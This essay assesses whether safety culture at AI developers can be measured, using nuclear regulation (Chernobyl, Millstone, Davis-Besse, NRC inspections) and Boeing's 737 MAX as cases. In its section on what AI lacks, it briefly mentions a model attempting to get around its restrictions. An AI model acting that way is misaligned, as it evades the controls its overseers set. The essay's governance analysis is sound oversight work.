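# Safety culture at AI companies as a governance metric for investors, buyers and regulators

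## What safety culture is and what a measure of it must do

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger in practice, especially when rules, deadlines and profit conflict. It includes how the organisation treats people who object. The term comes from nuclear power and has since spread to many other industries. Safety culture matters at the companies that build the most capable AI systems because they judge much of the danger in their products themselves, and outsiders have to decide how far to trust that judgement. Investors, buyers and regulators could each use a measure of it. Whether such a measure is possible depends on what safety culture consists of and how much evidence of it outsiders can see.

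### From Chernobyl to a definition

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident but left its meaning open. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group admitted that there was still no consensus on the meaning. It defined safety culture as the combination of traits and attitudes, in an organisation and its people, that makes safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance".

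That last phrase is hard to apply because nobody can say whether an issue got the attention it deserved without a view of how much it deserved. Nuclear engineers broadly agree on what a damaged reactor core can do, but people in AI have no such agreement about the worst their systems could do. Two fair-minded assessors could therefore watch a company make a decision and disagree about whether it was careless.

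Two accounts of Chernobyl give different main causes, but both cite poor safety culture. In 1986, INSAG attributed the accident mainly to the operators' actions. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) updated the findings in light of new information and attributed it mainly to the reactor's design. The diagnosis's persistence may mean that the concept identifies something deep, or that it is loose enough to fit any accident, and we can't tell which without a way to measure safety culture.

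The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) describes the attitudes that make up a safety culture as "commonly held", meaning that most people acknowledge a core of them, and "relatively stable", meaning that they change gradually. If a company's score jumps by a third in one quarter, the cause is probably something other than a change in its culture.

A change in measured safety culture is often a change in safety climate, which is what staff say about safety at one moment. The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) describes climate as the atmosphere in an organisation at a given time, and culture as more permanent and more deeply ingrained. Edgar Schein, an MIT organisational psychologist whose model of culture the IAEA adopted, treated climate as a surface product of underlying values and assumptions (Schein, 1999). A survey taken the week after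 redundancies will record a bad climate, but the habits that determine how the company handles a dangerous test result may not have changed.

Written policy is easier to tell apart from culture, although INSAG was inconsistent about the difference. In 1991 it called a company's statement of safety policy the primary indication of commitment at the top, yet the same report predicted that everyone in the industry would respond to its account of a good culture with "But this is what we do already". In the IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002), INSAG wrote more bluntly that excellent procedures on paper are very different from procedures that staff understand and apply, and that most people are adept at spotting a mismatch between fine words and reality. Staff can compare the policy with what happens at work, but an outsider reading it has only the words. The IAEA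 also describes organisations that treat safety purely as a matter of satisfying outside rules, and their paperwork could still be immaculate.

INSAG held that a plant's safety record reflects its culture over the long term, but the record may reflect very little over a few years, because severe accidents are rare and a careful operator and a lucky one will both avoid them. Good results can even do harm. INSAG's account of how safety typically declines begins with overconfidence, which it attributes partly to good past performance and praise from independent evaluators. A high outside rating that reassures an investor could therefore contribute to a decline in safety.

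### Three levels, and how far down an outsider can see

Schein divided culture into three levels. Artefacts, at the surface, are the things a visitor can see or hear; MIT Sloan, the business school where he taught, includes public documents among them. Espoused values, the next level down, are the reasons people give for what they do. Basic assumptions, the deepest level, are beliefs that members of a group take so much for granted that they rarely state them. Schein insisted in *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* that understanding a culture requires uncovering these assumptions.

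In the IAEA's examples, a safety policy statement and an awards ceremony are artefacts, "Safety is the top priority" is an espoused value, and "Risks have to be taken to achieve targets" is a basic assumption. A company could have all of these at once, and the assumption would determine what its staff did when safety and targets conflicted.

The IAEA gives the example of Japan before the Fukushima Daiichi accident, where people widely assumed that an accident on that scale was "simply unthinkable". People who hold such a belief do not notice that it is a belief, so nobody writes it into a policy. At an AI developer, the artefacts would include its safety framework (the published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models), its test reports and its release dates. The espoused values would include an executive's promise to hold back a dangerous model. The underlying assumption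 might be that a rival will release the same thing next month, so holding back achieves nothing. An outsider can read the framework and hear the promise.

To uncover a culture's underlying assumptions, Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, preferred group interviews to questionnaires, most of which he thought capture selected elements of a culture, usually how employees feel about their organisation. He described a colleague who asks workers what the important rules are, then whether it is ever acceptable to break one of them, and then why. The workers' reasons are the most revealing part. In New York, for example, utility workers went without safety glasses in manholes on hot days because the glasses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing. An inspector with the rulebook would have recorded a violation and probably put it down to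 carelessness.

Getting an answer like that requires a group of insiders who are willing to talk, and outsiders rarely have access to one at an AI company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent examination of the leading developers, notes that most third-party assessment relies on public information and publicly accessible products. Such material seldom shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

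Schein also doubted that a whole organisation shares a single set of assumptions about safety. Executives, engineers and operators each have their own, he argued. He quoted an executive who wanted "the world's best and cost effective safety program" and had not noticed that cost was his real concern. A single grade that averaged across the company would hide whose assumptions prevail when the groups disagree, which is what an outsider most needs to know.

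### What each user would do with the answer

An investor decides what to pay for a share and how to vote it. Fairly weak evidence can be enough, because an investor can respond by slightly changing the price they will pay, but they need to be able to rank companies. A buyer, such as a hospital group or a government department, decides which supplier to choose and on what terms. The buyer can use the contract to partly cover what it cannot find out beforehand, for instance by demanding notice of incidents or a right to inspect.

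Regulators decide where to inspect and what changes to order. A company will contest an order it dislikes, so the evidence behind the order has to withstand a challenge. INSAG accepted that safety culture "cannot be directly regulated". A regulator can require a reporting channel, or a named person who answers for each release, but it cannot require a belief. INSAG also pointed out that when an operator builds a better reporting system, the regulator will hear of more failures, and that if it overreacts it may stifle the improvement, which would make its own evidence worse.

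### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it would contain at an AI developer | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Safety framework and test reports; internal risk memos and board minutes | Anyone, for published ones. For internal ones, auditors the company admits, buyers who bargain for them, and regulators or courts with power to demand them |
| Staff surveys | Employees' views of safety at one moment, which is to say climate | The company. Others see results if it shares them or the law compels it |
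| Records of reports and responses | Concerns and near misses that staff reported, the reply to each, and the delay | The company, auditors with access, and regulators with the necessary powers; investors and buyers only by agreement |
| Testimony | Accounts by current and former employees | Anyone they will talk to, including journalists, regulators and courts. Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of the company) narrow the supply |
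| Conduct in incidents | How quickly the company disclosed, what it stopped, what it changed | Everyone, for what becomes public. Logs and internal messages go to investigators whom the company or the law lets in |

Records of reports and responses are probably the most underrated of these. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and INSAG cited research that near misses usually outnumber events with real consequences by at least ten to one. At that ratio, a company with five harmful incidents in its register should also have at least fifty near misses, and if it has only eight, staff are probably underreporting. INSAG was writing for nuclear plants and the ratio may not carry over to AI, but an assessor can still learn something from what is missing from the register. Investors and buyers hardly ever see it.

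An outside audit, in which an independent body with access to non-public information examines the company, is the obvious solution to this, but for now even an audit rests partly on trust in the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and interview staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, according to how far the auditor has to take the company's word. Current practice in AI reaches the first level at best. They do not think the third or fourth level is feasible yet, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out material deception by the company.

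### Four tests for an indicator

An indicator is something observable that people take as evidence of a quality they cannot observe directly. INSAG bases its approach on the idea that intangible attitudes have "tangible manifestations". This is plausible, but people still need to know which manifestations to trust.

A good indicator of safety culture has to track the culture itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 75% for having "a strong risk culture" because its framework mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. That score is defensible as a mark for the document, but it is close to useless as a measure of culture, since the only evidence is the company's description of itself.

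Different assessors should also arrive at the same answer. The same framework speaks of "open dialogue on ethical considerations". One analyst may conclude from that phrase that the company welcomes criticism, while another may want to see at least one example first. Public ratings of AI companies can diverge for this sort of reason. The two analysts will agree on how many days passed between a safety report and the written reply, provided that both can see the log.

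Safety culture is hard to compare across companies. If one AI developer logs 200 internal safety concerns in a year and another of the same size logs 20, the first may be more dangerous, or its staff may trust the reporting channel more. The IAEA warns managers that reported events can rise because people have gained the confidence to report them. Its *ASCOT Guidelines* (1994), written for teams that review safety culture at nuclear sites, do not use scores, because the aim is to find areas for improvement rather than to compare plants. Schein thought that there was "no ideal safety culture" to compare anyone with. A team trying to improve safety culture can work without such comparisons, but an investor choosing between two companies has to compare them, even if the method does not support it.

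Finally, the indicator has to be hard to fake. The IAEA noted in its discussion of regulation that indicators are often too easy to manipulate. An AI company could raise the share of staff who have completed safety training from 60% to 100% in a week without changing any decision about a model. Postponing a profitable release is harder to fake because it costs much more, although a company whose product was late anyway may say it delayed the release for safety.

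These requirements conflict. Training rates are easy to agree on and compare, but largely for the same reason they are easy to inflate. Conduct in a serious incident is hard to fake, but such incidents are rare and differ from one another, which makes them hard to compare. The IAEA concluded that no simple indicator measures the state of a safety culture, but still recommended looking for suitable indicators. That seems right, as long as users remember which requirement each indicator fails to meet.

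### Why dissenters get special attention

An internal dissenter is an employee who objects to a safety decision, whether or not the objection leaves the company. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing or danger through a channel that the law or a policy recognises. Both often know things that no outsider does, such as what a test found before somebody rewrote the summary. Retaliation is any harm done to a person for raising a concern, from a poor review to dismissal or legal action. Unlike a basic assumption, which leaves no written record, retaliation tends to produce documents such as an abruptly changed appraisal, a severance contract or a court filing.

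Hostility to criticism may also be an early sign of decline. In INSAG's stages of decline, overconfidence and complacency lead to denial, when people tend to reject negative findings from internal audits as invalid. Next they also reject criticism from regulators as biased, and the bodies responsible for oversight are often silent and afraid to confront management. The last stage is collapse, which everyone can recognise. If AI companies decline in the same order, their response to critics would show trouble before an accident. INSAG described this as a typical pattern at nuclear plants and gave no figures, so it is only a hypothesis worth checking elsewhere.

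The case against using dissent as a signal is serious. A dissenter may be wrong, and managers may have results from other teams that the dissenter never saw. Some dissenters have a grudge, and those who speak publicly may be quite unlike those who stay. If any objection could stop a release, every employee would have a veto, and in a field where experts dispute which risks are serious, somebody will object to nearly everything. INSAG also accepted that employees could be sanctioned for wilful acts, deliberate breaches of a workable procedure, and gross negligence, provided managers do not apply sanctions in a way that encourages people to conceal errors.

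These are reasons not to count dissenters or assume that they were right, but they are much weaker reasons not to examine how a company treated them. INSAG wanted managers to praise employees who stop work over a reasonable doubt about safety, and it did not require the doubt to prove correct. So an assessor can check, without judging the technical dispute, whether the objection reached someone with the power to act on it, whether that person gave reasons, and how the objector had fared a year later compared with colleagues who had kept quiet. One dismissal may have an innocent explanation, but five dismissals of people who had all raised concerns would be much harder to explain. An absence of recorded objections is harder to interpret, because staff may be either contented or afraid to object. A company that overruled ten objections, answered each in writing and later promoted two of the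 objectors has given better evidence of its culture than a company with no objections on record.

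## Nuclear power: how regulators and operators assess safety culture

Two bodies assess safety culture at US nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, bases its assessments on inspections and publishes most of its conclusions. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plants' owners founded and fund, sends reviewers from other plants and keeps the results confidential. Both have missed serious problems despite having much better access than outsiders usually get at an AI company.

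### An expectation without a rule

The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that come from a collective commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". It lists nine traits of a good culture: leaders' commitment to safety, finding and fixing problems, personal accountability, work processes, continuous learning, freedom to raise concerns, communication, respect, and a questioning attitude. A questioning attitude means that people avoid complacency and keep challenging existing conditions. The NRC added this trait late, after an INPO study showed strong support for it among plant staff.

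A policy statement guides the NRC's staff and tells plant owners what the agency expects, but it does not bind owners and cannot be enforced. The NRC also said that it had not developed the traits for use in inspections. Lochbaum (2014) complained in *NRC and Safety Culture*, a post on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, that the agency had declared good safety cultures "swell" but had taken no steps to require them.

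Although the NRC has inspectors inside every plant, it chose to infer culture from conduct. It said it can monitor a plant's performance, which may point to problem areas in the culture, but it "will not monitor or trend values." It left those to the companies.

The NRC's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) asked employers to maintain a "safety conscious work environment". The NRC's *Safety Conscious Work Environment* defines this as one in which managers encourage employees to raise safety concerns, review each concern promptly, prioritize it by its potential significance, resolve it, and tell the person who raised it what happened. In 2005 the NRC wrote that it expected this of every licensee and contractor, "although not required by regulation". It can, however, take enforcement action when a plant discriminates against someone for raising a concern.

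### Asking staff whether they dare to speak

The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) is the procedure for checking how well a plant finds and fixes its own faults, and it includes guidance on judging whether staff feel free to speak up. Inspectors interview mostly non-supervisory staff from several departments, and contractors who have worked at the site for at least six months. They can also run focus groups of eight to ten or more people, all at the same supervisory level so that nobody has to speak in front of a boss.

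The suggested questions include whether anyone the employee knows has hesitated to raise a concern, whether the employee trusts the confidentiality of the plant's employee concerns programme, and how management reacts when a safety concern disrupts the schedule. Inspectors also look for reasons for silence other than fear of punishment. Someone already working long overtime may not report a fault because the report would create more work, and someone whose last report led to a useless repair may see no point in filing another.

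Some warning signs are numerical, such as a plant's staff making more than three times the industry's average number of allegations to the NRC for at least two years running. Counts of these allegations are easier to interpret than counts of internal reports, because workers who trust the plant's own channel have less reason to go to the regulator. The comparison requires an industry average, and therefore many plants whose workers complain to the same regulator.

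### Millstone: independent oversight as a condition of restart

The NRC had to decide what would count as a repaired culture at Millstone, a site with three reactors in Connecticut. Employees there had complained for years that managers punished people who raised safety problems. The best known, an engineer named George Galatis, objected to the way the plant moved all of a reactor's fuel into its storage pool during refuelling, which he believed violated its licence. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three reactors were out of service, and an NRC review later that year concluded that managers had not tolerated dissent for at least several years.

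In October 1996 the NRC ordered the owner, Northeast Utilities, to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an independent overseer, subject to the agency's approval. The company chose Little Harbor Consultants, whose staff interviewed workers, read the files of the employee concerns programme and watched how managers dealt with disputes. They compared their findings with criteria for restart: workers had to be willing to raise concerns, line managers had to deal with those concerns properly, the concerns programme had to work as an alternative route, and management had to recognise the groups where trust had broken down and restore it.

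In 1997 two contractors lost their jobs after raising concerns about the plant's valves, and the overseer, Little Harbor, criticised how the company had dealt with them. The company then required a board of senior managers to review proposed discipline before it took effect. NRC inspectors now count such boards, which check whether disciplinary action would make other people less willing to speak up, among the signs of a healthy environment.

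The NRC let one reactor restart in 1998 and another in 1999, and the owner retired the third. The decision on culture rested on the overseer's judgement of interviews and case files, with no single score to pass. This is a persuasive way to assess one organisation, but workers knew the site's future depended on a restart, which may have influenced what they told the interviewers.

### Davis-Besse: good ratings and a hole in the reactor lid

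In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a roughly football-sized cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the coolant. The NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer, and its public safety indicators were green, the best rating.

For years, boric acid built up on the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and rust particles clogged the air monitors' filters. Staff had to change the filters far more often than normal, but each change looked like routine maintenance. A 2004 review by the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, found that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors had known about some of these symptoms without recognising their significance, and that the plant's good reputation had contributed to the lighter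 scrutiny. It also criticised the NRC for having no adequate way to assess safety culture. Earlier assessments had checked whether equipment met its targets but did not detect how readily the organisation tolerated an unexplained problem.

The NRC changed its inspections in response. In 2003, it strengthened resident inspectors' routine reviews of how plants handled problems and added reviews of longstanding issues and of lessons from other plants. In 2006, it revised its oversight process to address safety culture more fully, according to the chronology on its *Safety Culture Policy Statement* web page. Under the 2026 inspection procedure, inspectors still look back at least five years on some issues, such as boric acid accumulation.

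### From findings to a judgement on culture

The method that grew out of these reforms starts with small failures. An inspector who sees that a plant fell short of a standard records a finding if they judge the lapse to be more than minor. The NRC grades each finding by risk, from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red. Until 2026, the inspector also labelled the finding with the best-fitting cause from a list of 23 "cross-cutting aspects". Fourteen covered human performance, six covered how the plant found and fixed problems, and three covered the environment for raising concerns.

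According to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), six findings labelled with the same aspect within twelve months made a "theme". The agency could declare a "cross-cutting issue", its formal judgement that the plant had a broader weakness, only after the same theme had lasted for three assessment periods in a row.

The colours also place each plant in a column of the NRC's Action Matrix, a table that matches the agency's response to the plant's performance. Plants in the first column get only routine inspections. If a plant falls to the third column, inspectors independently determine whether weaknesses in safety culture caused or significantly contributed to its problems.

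The thresholds for themes and issues were high. Between 2015 and the 2025 review, plants reached the threshold for a theme 18 times, and the NRC declared only two cross-cutting issues. The older threshold of four findings would have produced 89 themes, half of them lasting a single assessment period. NRC staff concluded that plants were correcting their own problems before the regulator had to step in. Some inspectors thought the thresholds were too high to be useful. Both could be right, and the count of declared issues cannot settle the question because it would be low in either case.

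Better evidence comes from a 2020 NRC review. Plants that reached the threshold for a theme were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of the top column, and nearly twice as likely to have a "precursor" event, one that could have led towards a serious accident, within the next year. This is unusually good support for an indicator of safety culture. Its main weakness is that inspectors supply both the findings that make up a theme and many of those that move a plant between columns, so a closely inspected plant may do badly on both. This is less of a problem for precursor events, which the NRC identifies through a separate risk analysis. Still, even a doubled risk can be small, so many plants with themes may have had no trouble afterwards.

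### Lighter oversight since 2025

The NRC has since weakened several parts of this system. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to make inspection more efficient, and an executive order of May 2025 required it to cut unnecessary burdens. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a decision of 26 January, replaced the 23 labels with the three broad areas. Staff had argued that several labels often fitted the same finding and that inspectors wasted time choosing between them, which is a fair complaint about consistency. They also argued that the areas were the stronger indicator because themes had appeared twice as often at that level as at the level of single aspects. That doesn't follow, because a broad category fills up faster than a narrow one whether or not it measures anything better.

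Under the same decision, a plant now stays in the second column however many white findings it collects. Previously, three in one performance area put it in the third. Staff acknowledged that a plant kept in the second column would not get the safety culture review that comes with the third, though they suggested another inspection that could fill the gap. The immediate effect may be small, since no plant had reached the third column by accumulating white findings since 2015.

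Larger cuts followed on 25 March 2026, when the Commission voted for a framework that the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* calls leaner. Together with related changes, it reduces routine inspection by 38%, which would take a typical two-reactor site from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250.

The NRC cut the team inspection of how a plant finds and fixes problems more than most other inspections. Staff had proposed abolishing the separate team and giving its work to other inspections. One commissioner objected in a published vote that this would lose "a fresh perspective", a reasonable worry after Davis-Besse. The Commission kept the team but cut it from four people to two, sent it every three years instead of every two, and confined it to the plant's corrective action programme, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions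 to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC's *Change Notice 26-038* (2026) shows that by September the visit had been shortened to one week.

That team's assessment no longer covers whether staff feel free to speak. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of slides by Obadina and Siwy for the agency, lists the review of obstacles to the free flow of information as an optional annual sample. Interviews and focus groups were once a regular part of the team's visit. They remain in the manual, but only as methods that inspectors "may" use.

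The NRC will also have fewer findings from which to judge safety culture. Inspectors already left minor lapses out of their findings, and the Commission has revised the test for what counts as more than minor. The NRC acknowledges that it will record fewer findings of very low significance as a result. The new screening guidance took effect on 18 May 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Themes depend on the number of findings, so they will become rarer even if nothing changes at the plants. However, the Commission told staff to reconsider the threshold for a theme or propose another objective method.

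The case for lighter oversight rests on performance. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that over 25 years precursor events fell by about 60% and emergency shutdowns fell to about half their early rate, while inspection hours hardly changed. It gives these figures more weight than the number of green findings, which varied with how each regional office interpreted "more than minor". The argument is strong for equipment and operations but weaker for culture, because decline in INSAG's account also starts from good results.

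The public ratings do little to distinguish one plant from another. For 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. An investor could still use the ratings to spot a plant in obvious trouble.

### Peer review behind closed doors

The owners of American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visits each site, watches work, interviews employees and gives the plant an overall rating. INPO tells the company's executives the rating but does not publish it. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reportedly considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor one can cost the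 owner money.

Because the reviews are confidential, a plant manager can admit a weakness to a reviewer from another company without making it public. The reviewers also have the experience to recognise a neglected control room. Owners have a reason to be strict with one another, since an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. But outsiders cannot check whether the reviewers were too lenient, and linking insurance premiums to the results gives managers a reason to impress the reviewers as well as to improve the plant. INPO's reviewers had visited Davis-Besse while the corrosion was developing, and they did not prevent it either.

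Under an agreement with INPO, NRC inspectors can look at its otherwise confidential findings where a plant has recorded them in its own system for fixing problems, but shareholders and customers cannot. When NRC staff considered dropping the cross-cutting programme, they suggested relying more on these industry assessments.

### What staff surveys can predict

Surveys are cheaper than inspections and much easier to repeat. Outside nuclear power, Boeing surveys its staff about safety, and the European Union's code for AI developers includes surveys among its indicators of risk culture. Nuclear power offers one of the few tests of whether survey answers track performance. INPO surveyed plant staff in 2010, partly to see whether the answers supported the traits in the NRC's draft policy, and NRC researchers oversaw the work.

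Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes published an analysis of this survey in the journal *Safety Science* in 2014. It covered about 2,900 people at 63 sites, nearly every nuclear power site in the country. They used statistical analysis to group the answers into factors, such as management's commitment to safety and willingness to raise concerns. They compared each site's average scores with measures of its performance from around the time of the survey and the following year. Sites with better scores tended to perform better at the time. The relationship with later performance was less consistent, and the researchers treated it as tentative.

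If scores and performance match in the same year, a good culture may have improved performance, or a bad year may have led staff to rate the culture lower. A third factor, such as an owner with enough money to replace old equipment and hire more people, could improve both. Scores that predicted the next year's performance would rule out some of these explanations, but not the wealthy owner. The site averages are also rough, because 2,900 people across 63 sites is only about 46 per site.

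Research in other industries raises the same doubt about the direction of cause and effect. In a 2010 meta-analysis of studies on safety climate and workplace injuries, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's later climate somewhat better than climate predicted later injuries. Both correlations were modest, between about −0.2 and −0.3 for whole organisations. A correlation of −0.25 means that differences in climate account for roughly 6% of the variation in injuries, which is enough to justify running a survey but much too little to predict which company will have the next accident. Injuries are also far more common than the severe failures that matter most at a reactor or an AI developer, and a climate that reduces falls from ladders may do little to prevent those failures.

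### What AI lacks

The NRC's method depends on conditions that nuclear regulators took decades to build. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every site, where they see how people behave day to day. No regulator is known to keep permanent inspectors inside an AI company. An inspector who visits once a year, or who reads only what the company sends, would have to infer most of what a resident inspector sees directly.

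The performance data would be even harder to reproduce. An emergency shutdown is the same kind of event at every reactor, and the NRC has kept its criteria for precursor events fairly consistent for 25 years. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. One company may record a model's attempt to get around its restrictions as a serious incident, while another records it as an ordinary bug. The models also change every few months. Without an agreed measure of safety performance, nobody can test whether an indicator of culture predicts it.

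Even with perfect data there would be too few companies. Suppose that an analyst rates nine AI developers on safety culture and compares the ratings with some measure of harm. By the usual convention, a correlation counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. The smallest correlation that qualifies is

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

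where $n$ is the number of companies and $t$ is the critical value from a standard table. For nine companies $t$ is 2.365, so the correlation must exceed about 0.67 in either direction. With 63 nuclear sites, the threshold is only about 0.25, roughly the strength of the relationships that Beus and colleagues found.

If the true correlation among AI companies were also 0.25, a study of nine companies would reach significance only about one time in ten. A study with an 80% chance of detecting it would need more than 120 companies, far more than the number that develop the most capable models. Even a significant result would be imprecise, because an observed correlation of 0.67 among nine companies is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.92. If the analyst tried 20 unrelated indicators on the same nine companies, the probability that at least one would appear significant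 by chance would be 64%.

Following each company for several years would add fewer independent data points than it seems, because a company's culture changes little from year to year. Comparing teams within a company might work better, if the company released the figures. For the foreseeable future, any claim to have shown statistically that a culture score predicts safety at AI companies will probably be unfounded.

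Little Harbor, Millstone's overseer, did not need a large sample because it examined one company closely, followed individual complaints to their outcome, and could see whether managers behaved differently the next time somebody objected. An overseer could examine an AI company in the same way if the company opened its files and let its staff talk. Northeast Utilities tolerated the scrutiny because it could not restart its reactors without it, whereas an AI company that invited an overseer voluntarily could also ask it to leave.

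## Boeing: staff surveys, an expert panel and a shareholder suit

In 2016, Boeing asked some of its safety staff whether they had come under undue pressure. Investors and passengers learned the result only after two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software that relied on a single faulty sensor forced the nose down. Congress, a panel of safety experts and two groups of shareholders have since obtained thousands of pages of internal documents. Their work lets readers compare what people inside Boeing knew about its culture with what outsiders could have found out.

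### The survey of certification staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, but it delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), these employees approve designs and witness tests on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays its ODA employees, but they must act independently of the company in this work.

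In the 2016 survey, 39% of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure", The New Daily (2020) reported. The FAA certified the 737 MAX the following March. The FAA requires companies to keep interference out of certification work altogether, so the acceptable figure is close to zero. That makes 39% informative even without the number of respondents and the comparisons with earlier years or other manufacturers that a survey figure usually needs. The result gave Boeing a strong reason to find out which managers were applying pressure, and over which decisions. It does not prove that anyone approved a flaw in the 737 MAX under pressure, because some respondents may have had other aircraft in mind and others may have resisted.

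Outsiders had no such opportunity. The survey appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation involving about 600,000 pages of records. According to Claims Journal (2020), the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on certification staff in June 2019 and March 2020, after both aircraft had crashed. In July 2020, lawmakers were still asking for survey data to help them judge the FAA's own safety culture.

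### What the expert panel could see

Congress ordered a fuller examination in a 2020 law on aircraft certification. The FAA selected a panel of experts from government and the aviation industry, who worked from March 2023 to February 2024. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* contains their 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

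The panel had far better access than any investor. It received more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two of its unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with people at Boeing and the FAA. The Boeing interviewees came from six sites and ranged from line workers to senior executives and a member of the board.

As a condition of this access, panel members signed non-disclosure agreements with Boeing and the FAA, which prevented them from using assistants to review the material and from publishing anything proprietary. Boeing had marked the documents as proprietary, so readers cannot check the panel's conclusions against them. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. If the briefing had any effect, it probably made them more guarded, which makes their criticisms more credible.

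The panel was not wholly independent of the regulator either, since one member managed the FAA office that oversees Boeing's certification work. The panel still criticised the FAA. It reported accounts of FAA managers overruling their own specialists, without consulting them, through agreements with Boeing.

The panel acknowledged that it relied mainly on qualitative judgement. It published no survey percentages and did not say how many interviewees had made each complaint, so a later panel could not tell from the report how much Boeing's safety culture had improved. The panel recommended that Boeing assess its safety culture regularly, with help from outside professionals.

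### Procedures that met the standard

In 2015, Boeing promised the FAA that it would introduce a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding, assessing and controlling risks. The FAA accepted the system for Boeing's commercial aircraft business in 2020. The FAA's expert panel found that the written procedures followed the frameworks of the FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport.

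However, many employees could not explain the system or its purpose. The panel described a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. It thought Boeing had written the documents mainly to satisfy the standards, without translating them into the language people used at work. Boeing also kept changing them. One new version of the main manual listed its changes only as a "Major Rewrite", so readers had to work out what was different. Employees in all kinds of jobs doubted that the system would last.

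Boeing's own measures would not have revealed the problem. The company counted how many employees had completed safety training but did not measure whether they had understood it. It had also taken several steps to protect certification staff from interference. When the panel asked for figures on whether these steps had worked, Boeing provided none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively checking.

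The panel did find that training had become more practical each year and that a programme in which volunteers explained the system to their colleagues was working well. But an outsider comparing Boeing's manuals with the international standard would have rated the company well, even though many of its employees did not know what the manuals required of them.

Executive pay was easier for outsiders to examine. The panel calculated from Boeing's published shareholder documents that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus award for 2022. That figure is more informative than Boeing's statement in the same year that safety was its "top priority". It does not prove that executives neglected safety, because they could lose far more than a bonus after a serious accident.

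### Why employees feared retaliation

Boeing introduced a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up in 2019. Employees told the FAA's expert panel that they did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous, and most preferred to report problems to their manager. This may work well with a good manager, but the panel could not verify that anyone recorded these reports or followed them up systematically. Employees who filed a formal report did not always hear what happened to it.

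Managers who decided pay, promotion and discipline could also investigate safety reports, including those from their own chain of command. This made some employees hesitate to raise concerns, and it could deter them even if they had never seen anyone punished for doing so.

In 2021, Boeing separated the certification staff's organisation from the design engineers and business units. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions about salaries and who would be furloughed first. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still answered to the old ones. A company supervisor with power over an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's certification work.

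Some of these employees said that after they raised concerns about interference or retaliation, their managers' behaviour changed or they received new assignments they had not asked for. The panel did not rule on individual cases. Its findings about who investigates whom are stronger evidence than these accounts, because anyone with the organisation chart and the procedures can check them. Even a mistaken fear of retaliation does damage, because a mechanic who expects punishment may not report a loose part.

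A Boeing spokesperson responded that the company had taken important steps "but there is more work to do", according to NTD. In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations and promised to track each to completion (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). Completion will be easier to track than whether employees trust the changes. For example, Boeing could carry out the recommendation to explain Speak Up's anonymity better by sending every employee a clear email, but employees might not believe in that anonymity any more than before.

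### The directors' duty of oversight

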